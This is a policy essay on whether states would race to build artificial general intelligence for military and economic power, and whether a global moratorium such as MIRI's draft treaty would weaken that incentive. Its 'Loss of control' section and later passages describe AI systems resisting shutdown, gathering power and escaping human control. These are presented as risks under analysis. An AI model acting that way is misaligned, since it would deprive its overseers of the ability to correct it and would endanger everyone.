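# Why states might pursue artificial general intelligence as an instrument of power, and whether a global moratorium would weaken the incentive

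## What AGI is and why governments see it as a source of power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all cognitive work, including work that matters to armed forces, at least as well as skilled people. Some governments and analysts think that the first state to build it could dominate its rivals, and that this prospect is already pushing states to hurry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project that produced the first atomic bombs (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Others see the same danger and call for a moratorium, a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Such a halt might ease the pressure to race, leave it unchanged, or drive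 development into secret programmes. Which is most likely depends first on what a state would gain from AGI.

### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires only the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, while Rendall and colleagues require the level of the most competent people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of ten abilities that psychologists measure in people, each weighted at 10 per cent. A system counts as AGI when it scores 100 per cent, the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. That score is out of date, but the unevenness is more useful because it shows that a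 machine can be far ahead of most people at one thing and lack an ability every adult has.

For a defence ministry, the exact threshold for AGI matters less than the kinds of work a system can do. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd of the research organisation RAND, describes systems that could match or exceed people in nearly all domains of economic and military significance. A system could meet that description and still fail part of a psychologist's test.

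Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe an ASI that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. ASI comes up in arguments about AGI because an AGI that could do AI research could help build its successor. Nobody knows whether repeating this process would keep speeding up progress or stall for lack of chips, electricity or ideas.

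By late 2026, AI had surpassed people in some kinds of cognitive work but not in others. AI systems had solved a famous open problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many in a form that a computer can check. They had also translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues list these feats and add that the most demanding are still expensive to run, and that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

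### From AI to national power

Automated research speeds up all the other routes. AI has already found faster methods for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of an AI model's running time, and better circuits for chips in production, so some of its output is already used to develop AI.

Cheaper cognitive work would bring economic growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Sceptics reply, according to Rendall and colleagues, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer or stronger.

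Cyber operations are the route to power with the most demonstrated results so far. OpenAI's systems found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let an intruder who already had some access to a machine gain more control over it. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent.

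The use of AI in weapons design is more speculative. AI systems already run tournaments among competing hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs, and a defence laboratory could use the same kind of search for materials or missile guidance. Mitre is instead concerned that a model could help people without a laboratory through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.

The US military already uses ordinary commercial AI for intelligence analysis and command. The Pentagon's AI chief said its Maven software has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing military data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). But the Pentagon was due to move all its classified work off Anthropic's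 models by October 2026 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

These routes could give a state power at very different speeds, and Mitre's testimony describes two cases. In one, AGI suddenly yields a "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate. The first-mover advantage, meaning what a state gains by developing AGI before its rivals, would then be enormous, and a lag of months could matter. In the other, AGI shifts the military balance gradually as armed forces adopt it, for instance by making hidden submarines and missile launchers easier to find. Being first would then matter less, and more would depend on how well a state's armed forces adopted AGI.

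### The balance of power and the security dilemma

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. States try to keep it from shifting against them by arming, finding allies, and sometimes attacking a rival that is still growing stronger. The textbook case is the coalitions against Napoleon, in which states with little else in common fought together to prevent any one state from dominating, although three of their alliances fell apart before they won. Rendall and colleagues point out that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it brings, as a cause of war. AGI could cause such a shift quickly, and states could fear one long before it happens.

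Fear can lead states to build up their power even when they want nothing from each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that no world government enforces promises, so each state must protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When other states respond in kind, they all spend more without becoming safer.

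In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is driven most by how badly a state would suffer if a rival's cheating caught it unprepared. A state can wait and see if it could survive the cheating, but not if it expects one mistake to be fatal. He gives an example from the 1950s that could also apply to AGI. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought America's margin was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

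How bad the security dilemma gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell forces for attack from forces for defence. Jervis combined the possible answers to these two questions into four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces for attack and defence look alike | The worst world: arms races, and reasons to strike first | A dilemma, but peaceful states can often be safe together |
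| They look different | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | The safest world |

The top row, where offensive and defensive forces look alike, matters most for AI. When the two look different, a peaceful state can buy forts without frightening anyone, an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys, and states satisfied with the status quo can sign a treaty banning the weapons that are good for attacking. When the two look alike, these benefits disappear. A peaceful state acquires what an aggressor would acquire, and its neighbours have to guess its intentions. The top left corner is the worst because attack also has the advantage there, so the neighbours cannot safely assume the state is peaceful. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, partly because leaders believed, until trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, that whoever attacked first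 would win.

Civilian and military AI are often hard to tell apart. The chips used to train a model to write software can also train one to break into it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that nuclear programmes have visible plants and few civilian uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often "functionally identical". Central Command has used Claude, and Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary also used it to try to target US naval forces, as CBS News reported in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The Pentagon's AI portal offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini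 in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and millions of civilians use products with the same names.

Whether AI favors attackers or defenders is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI can shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The balance may be different for computer networks or submarines.

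AI capability is also hard to measure. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan and the United States could argue over whether Japan should have 60 or 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers because both sides could count cruisers. Nobody can count AI capability this way. Inspectors might manage to count chips, but capability also depends on algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the compute (computing power) needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year. The algorithmic gains require no new buildings or chips. Over three years, they alone would give a data centre that looked the same from outside 27 times the effective compute.

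Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI ability are imprecise, so two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Governments could also act on mistaken beliefs about the technology. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe, and that fear alone of a rival's coming breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage to keep the rival from becoming stronger.

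### Loss of control

Unlike a race to build battleships, a race to build AGI risks loss of control, an outcome in which an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop or correct it. Rendall and colleagues describe how this might happen. Developers reward a system for what it does in training without knowing why it does it, so it may behave differently once deployed. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to gather them and to keep people from switching it off. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is absent. When a state falls behind a rival, it loses roughly what the rival gains, but if a superintelligence escapes control, the country that built it, its rival and countries that never trained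 a model all lose. A state's own caution does not protect it, because the least careful developer can lose control of a system and harm everyone.

### What a moratorium is

A moratorium on AI is an agreed halt to development beyond a stated limit, lasting until stated conditions are met. The limit might be an amount of compute for training a single model, and one condition might be good evidence that developers can keep control of what they build. People could still use and sell AI that falls below the limit.

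Some policies that sound similar to a moratorium would affect the incentive to race differently. A slowdown would delay AGI but leave it within reach. A state that bans chip exports to a rival goes on building AI itself and hopes to widen the gap, whereas a moratorium stops both. A ban on a single weapon or use, such as software that decides on a nuclear launch, leaves the general capability untouched. It also requires inspectors to recognise what is banned, which they often could not do with AI. That difficulty is one argument for halting the underlying technology instead. Vaynman and Volpe conclude instead that leading states and companies should agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

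### Prize or fear

Whether a moratorium would weaken the incentive to race depends on where the incentive comes from. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out what someone must believe in order to favour racing, including that AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, and that some rival is racing already or soon will be. A state that rejected the first belief would have much less to fear from losing the race, and one that rejected the second would have no need to hurry. Fear and ambition are hard to separate here, because a state fears a rival's getting AGI only if it thinks AGI is worth having. Jervis found the same mix of motives in Germany in 1914. Historians ask whether Germany went to war to become a world power or to protect the position it had, and he thought the question partly misleading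 because German leaders saw war as the best route to both.

Governments with these two motives would still respond to a halt in opposite ways. A government that is building AGI only because it fears a rival could stop once it saw that the rival had stopped. A government that wants the advantages of AGI for itself might see a halt as a chance to get ahead while everyone else had stopped. People who want to race, to halt, or to deter without halting disagree about whether governments are driven by those advantages, by fear that a rival might gain them, or by both.

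## The case for reaching AGI first

People who want the United States to reach AGI first mostly fear what China would do with it. They also argue that a country with a comfortable lead would have time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that he captures the essence of the view and has reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington.

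### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner writes more about superintelligence than AGI because he expects AGI to automate AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. His argument has four premises.

1. **Superintelligence confers decisive military power.** Billions of automated scientists and engineers could work through a century of military invention in less than a decade, and armies without their help would be "hopelessly outclassed".
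2. **An authoritarian state would use it to rule.** It could impose its will abroad and make its government permanent at home. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might turn on them, but robots would obey one leader perfectly, and AI could check every citizen for dissent.
3. **A lead can be partly spent on safety.** A country two years ahead could "cash in" some of that time, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems.
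4. **A safety regime is best negotiated from strength.** Once China saw that it could not win, the United States would offer to leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

Aschenbrenner's evidence for the military premise is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence squeezes a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be about as large as America's lead over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would let a country destroy even a nuclear arsenal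 before its owner could use it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the analogy is imperfect. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also fought with weapons it had already built and crews who had trained on them, whereas a superintelligence would start with only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply fast and that hacking needs no factory.

The argument also requires a rival that can compete. Aschenbrenner thought China could outbuild the United States and steal what it could not invent. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire American grid has, it could already make usable AI chips, and American laboratories guarded their algorithms badly. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such writing helps bring about the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence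 and may feel compelled to race if Americans keep announcing a race. But Aschenbrenner expected soaring AI revenues, trillion-dollar data centres and the automation of programming to alert Beijing. China can see those developments whatever Americans write, although American rhetoric could still affect what Beijing thinks Washington would do with a lead.

### The Commission and the Action Plan

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) came out five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The first of its ten key recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. The secretary of defence would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which moves them ahead of other orders. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as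 a whole.

The Commission defined AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to a machine with the abilities of a skilled person. It reasoned that whoever leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power and profit from it far into the century. Its key findings put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They described Chinese work on military AI, such as unmanned vehicles, but no Chinese drive for AGI. The recommendation therefore rested more on the expected advantages of reaching AGI first than on any sign that China was about to do so.

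With *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House made racing the stated policy of the US government. President Trump introduced the plan with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction does not mention AGI. It describes the prize as a market, in which "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military benefits. The administration therefore wanted to cut regulation, build data centres and power stations quickly, and persuade allies to build on American technology.

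The contest for a share of the world's AI customers is different from Aschenbrenner's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the Action Plan among the calls to race, but they also say that a race needs a defined end point, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. Market share has no end point either. A moratorium on the most advanced development would leave much of this commercial contest running, since companies could still sell everything below the limit. But it would conflict with another of the administration's aims, to have the most powerful AI systems in the world.

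The two programmes also conflict in practice. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to lock down their secrets, while the White House encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run. He also relied on an alliance of democracies. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the White House plan from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out that talk of "dominance" is hard to reconcile with asking allies to depend on American technology. Foreign governments were already worried about relying on American cloud companies.

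### Speed as a way out of uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also favours speed, but her argument does not depend on AGI giving the first state to build it a decisive advantage. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, and that faster development would shorten it. During that period, states know that a powerful technology is coming but not how close their rivals are to it, which worsens the security dilemma and makes miscalculation more likely.

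She also expects AGI to calm crises. She imagines governments using it mainly for forecasting and less for weapons. Before ordering a blockade, a government could simulate its effects inside the other country and estimate the likelihood of retaliation through proxies. If rivals ran separate systems but agreed on common methods for testing them, their forecasts might converge, and each would be less likely to misread the other.

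Kreps adds the condition that governments must be able to follow one another's progress through such things as published test results and the scale of computing in use. Otherwise, a faster race would only leave less time to work out what the other side was doing. Miles Brundage, whose chapter in the same collection opposes hers, thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes developers cut corners. The editors suggest that the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely.

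Two further problems are harder for her to answer. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of ambiguity to cut short. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, little of that period remains. Her historical example also works against her argument. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as products of nuclear uncertainty, but all of them came after the bomb existed, and the Cuban crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet test. The arrival of AGI might likewise start a period of uncertainty, especially if more capable successors followed every few months.

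### Why they reject a halt

Kreps admits that openness could be one-sided. Democracies might publish their results to signal restraint or reassure allies, while China might calculate that secrecy would give it a first-mover advantage. Supporters of racing can make the same point against a moratorium. Journalists, courts, shareholders and disgruntled employees would make an American breach hard to hide, but Washington would have to take much of China's compliance on trust. The Commission accused China of "blatant disregard for global norms and international agreements".

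Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see its military value. This would be true even between two democracies. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a crash programme to build a few bombs could have overturned the balance of power. He thinks an AI halt would resemble complete disarmament, because a few months' lead might be decisive. On this reasoning, a secret programme would become more valuable the more faithfully other countries stopped, so a moratorium would increase the temptation to pursue AGI.

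Some supporters of racing add that a halt would do little for safety. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report these supporters' argument, researchers learn to control advanced AI by studying capable systems, and may eventually hand much of the research to those systems. Stopping AI development would then slow safety research as well. A moratorium would hinder work on problems that appear only in models beyond the limit, but it would have less effect on problems that researchers can already study, because they would keep access to existing models.

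The claim that democracies would comply more faithfully also depends on their staying open. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories secured against spies and working with the intelligence agencies, and the Commission modeled its proposal on one of the most secret projects in American history. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. If Washington followed Aschenbrenner's and the Commission's advice, Beijing would have more trouble detecting an American breach.

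### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner concedes that a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety", and says the United States would then "almost certainly race, no holds barred". A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months in front, but one only two months ahead would end the same pause four months behind.

So the safety premise holds only if the leading state has a large lead and knows it. AI capability is hard to measure from outside, and a theft could erase a lead before the victim noticed. A government unsure whether it was two years or two months ahead would have reason to plan for two months, particularly if it believed losing would be permanent. Aschenbrenner's military premise makes this worse, because if a lead of a few months could be decisive, as he argues, giving up any of it looks reckless.

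The record of the leading companies is not encouraging, because they hurried in response to one another even though they were ahead of everyone else in the world. Brundage found that outside testers now typically get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if others do.

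A government could behave differently. The Action Plan includes investment in understanding and controlling AI systems, and in testing advanced models for national security risks. But its main method is to remove rules that might slow developers down. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a sympathetic reading, treats "the freedom to innovate and invest" as the key to winning. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human aims. The best argument for racing is that a country which is behind cannot risk slowing down at all, so a lead is necessary even if it is not sufficient. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect a government that won its lead by treating caution as a handicap to become cautious near the end.

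### Would China let the United States finish?

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack. In a note, Aschenbrenner himself predicts "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence data centres before its lead becomes permanent, but he hopes that a timely offer to China would prevent sabotage. China may not need missiles to disable American data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes them as highly exposed to espionage and disruption because they rely on key components from Chinese factories, many of which an adversary could compromise.

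China might hold back. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But China would become less restrained as the evidence of an American breakthrough grew stronger. A two-year American lead would help greatly with safety, but it would also give Beijing two years in which to see that it was losing.

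Aschenbrenner would have the United States promise China non-interference, but nothing obvious would hold the United States to its word once it had gained overwhelming power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when the likely winner cannot credibly commit itself in advance. Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI might one day help states make binding promises, but China would not yet know whether such promises worked when it had to decide whether to act.

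### Could the winner become a dictatorship?

What Aschenbrenner says about robot police and machines that detect dissent applies to any government that has them. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. An American president or a small group at a leading company would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

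Aschenbrenner writes that it would be hard for "anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use such power, Americans included, and he puts his hope in the Constitution's division of authority. He says he does not know what the right values are, and he prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes. His argument supports the view that a country with elections and independent courts at the start is less likely to end in tyranny than one without them. The risk would depend partly on how the country won the race, because a secret crash programme run by the executive would give a few people control of the technology when outside checks mattered most.

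Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that an American victory would be better for the world from the claim that racing serves America's own interest. The second claim does not depend on trusting American democracy, since any state would rather hold such power than face a rival that holds it. But it applies equally to China, where a strategist could make Aschenbrenner's argument with the two countries swapped.

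### Negotiating from strength

Aschenbrenner supports his final premise with the example of nuclear weapons. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for not building bombs, and he regards this kind of American leadership as the only approach "that's been shown to work". But America's nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, produced no international agreement on control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after five states had tested bombs, and the Soviet Union helped write it.

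The regime he wants would also need much of what he thinks a moratorium lacks, including a way to check that China and every other state with enough chips was not secretly building a superintelligence. American superiority might make it easier to demand inspections and punish violations than it would be under a treaty between equals, but both countries would first have to survive the race. Supporters of a moratorium want to negotiate before either side is close to winning.

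## The case for a global moratorium

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state that accepts the two main assumptions behind the case for racing should prefer a mutual halt. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Most other calls to halt AI begin with the danger of the technology.

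### How the case for racing turns against itself

An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's ability to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore have to expect a finished American superintelligence to leave them defenceless. If their leaders are as rational and well informed as the case for racing assumes, they have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the system is ready. A cyberattack or a limited conventional strike might be enough, and could look less risky than waiting because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

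Katzke and Futerman consider several ways the United States might race without this danger and find a problem with each. If America's rivals had not grasped what superintelligence means, they would not be racing and there would be nobody to beat. Washington might try to hide the project, but foreign intelligence services can watch energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, but security that stops them gives China more reason to use force.

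This is a strong argument, but war would not be certain, because leaders might not believe that a particular project was about to succeed until it was too late.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence is militarily decisive, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. It would be worse because a system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would be more likely because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive lead would probably require a very fast jump in ability. Researchers would then have little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked, and the race would draw money and staff away from that research.

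Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of a superintelligence, whoever ran the system could still turn it against the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think it would need to obey constitutional principles even against its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Engineers would need help from political philosophers and lawyers to work out how to build that in, and a fast, secret project would leave little room for that help.

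These dangers do not deter every government equally. A ruler who expects to control the system personally might welcome the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman also assume, like many supporters of racing, that states mainly want to be safe. The White House's talk of "dominance" fits that assumption badly, and a government that wants to dominate others may accept risks that one acting out of fear would not.

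A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence might still race to build one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds, and accepts a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both states would rather stop and each races only if it expects the other to.

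### What would make a halt weaken the incentive

A moratorium could remove even an ambitious government's incentive to race, because no state could dominate others with a superintelligence that nobody can build. This works only if the halt covers every country that could build one, and restricts better algorithms as well as bigger computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A state that could cheat successfully would also still have an incentive to build a superintelligence.

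A moratorium could also remove the fear that a rival will get there first. This would work only if each government could see that the others had stopped, and if fear was its main reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman think even very imperfect inspections could be enough, because both sides have so much to lose from a race. A state that thinks the technology is less dangerous can tolerate less doubt, so the governments that worry least about AI would need the strictest inspections. In their example, the United States can live with almost a 10 per cent chance that China is building a superintelligence. If it put its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that China had stopped.

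A lead of a few months may decide the outcome near the end of a race. The same lead is worth less if everyone stops much earlier, because a state that broke the agreement would still have a long way to go. The limit must therefore be far enough below superintelligence for others to notice a breakout, or rush to build the forbidden capability, and stop it in time. Aschenbrenner's objection that a few months' cheating could overturn the balance of power is strongest against a late halt. Better algorithms also shorten the distance to superintelligence, so a fixed limit on computing would permit more capable models every year.

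Finally, a halt would give researchers time to learn whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If they found good evidence that nobody could, governments would have no reason to want one, because it would endanger their own countries too. But researchers would need to make progress using only the models the halt allowed, and rival governments would need to believe the same results. If control turned out to be easy, building a superintelligence would look safer and more attractive, and the race could resume. Governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what happens when the halt ends.

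### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full draft treaty, with articles, definitions and numbers. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would halt AI development before AGI could automate AI research, and it might last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that handles daily business. Other countries would join the agreement, and the council could admit some of them as members.

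The main limits apply to training, the process that creates a model or improves an existing one. Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetical steps a computer performs.

| Type of training | Total computing | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
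| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, except for special exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Many existing models were trained with more computing than the top limit would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these for anyone to download, so governments could not recall them. The stricter limit on further training would at least stop people from improving them much.

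Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore continue to work unsupervised but could not easily train a forbidden model.

The draft restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply cut the computing it needs. It also restricts research on training AI across many scattered computers, better chip designs and better ways of making AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop better algorithms from improving AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,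 cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

Under the moratorium, people could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT, and researchers could keep developing AI for specific tasks, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. The technical body could exempt some of these projects from the training limits.

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which gives them a reason to join. Members could impose sanctions on any country, inside or outside the agreement, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build a superintelligence. As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, but they could not annex territory or change the country's government. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, because rational states would have no reason to build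 a superintelligence once they trusted the others not to. MIRI's draft does not rely on every state being rational, but a strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the halt was meant to prevent.

**Ending the halt.** Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- AI safety researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of control.
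- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- An internationally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Members would review the agreement every three years, and a state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*. During those months, the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence. Fundamental changes would need the consent of the whole council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force as long as both remained members.

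When they wrote the draft, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on the training of new models, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. They warned that delay would change this, and AI's achievements in mathematics and programming by late 2026 suggest that it has. A halt that began now would probably also have to restrict how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections.

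### A ban, a slowdown and a one-month pause

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and most of the public is firmly in favour. More than 50,000 people soon signed it, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon.

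CAIS, a safety research group, called this proposal a moratorium, but one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, disagreed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that he described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal has the basic form of a moratorium, but it has no limit that an inspector could measure and no plan for persuading China. It also leaves states free to build AGI, provided they stop short of superintelligence, so much of the race could continue.

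*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, mainly describes a slowdown, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a programme called Plan A. They first stop all new training while they negotiate, according to an *Executive summary* of the scenario. In the early 2030s they resume training under a shared limit on AI capabilities, which they raise for both countries at the same time. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones. By then both countries would have AGI, without either having reached it first.

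The AI Futures Project considered a permanent halt, which it calls Plan S, and rejected it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project's scenario, explains that arms agreements tend to break down, and that hardware and algorithms improve until a small laboratory could train a dangerous model. The planners also expect about 1.5 per cent of existing AI chips to escape detection, and estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A ten-year halt could therefore be safe, but a fifty-year halt would not be. MIRI would address improvements in hardware and algorithms by banning much of the research behind them.

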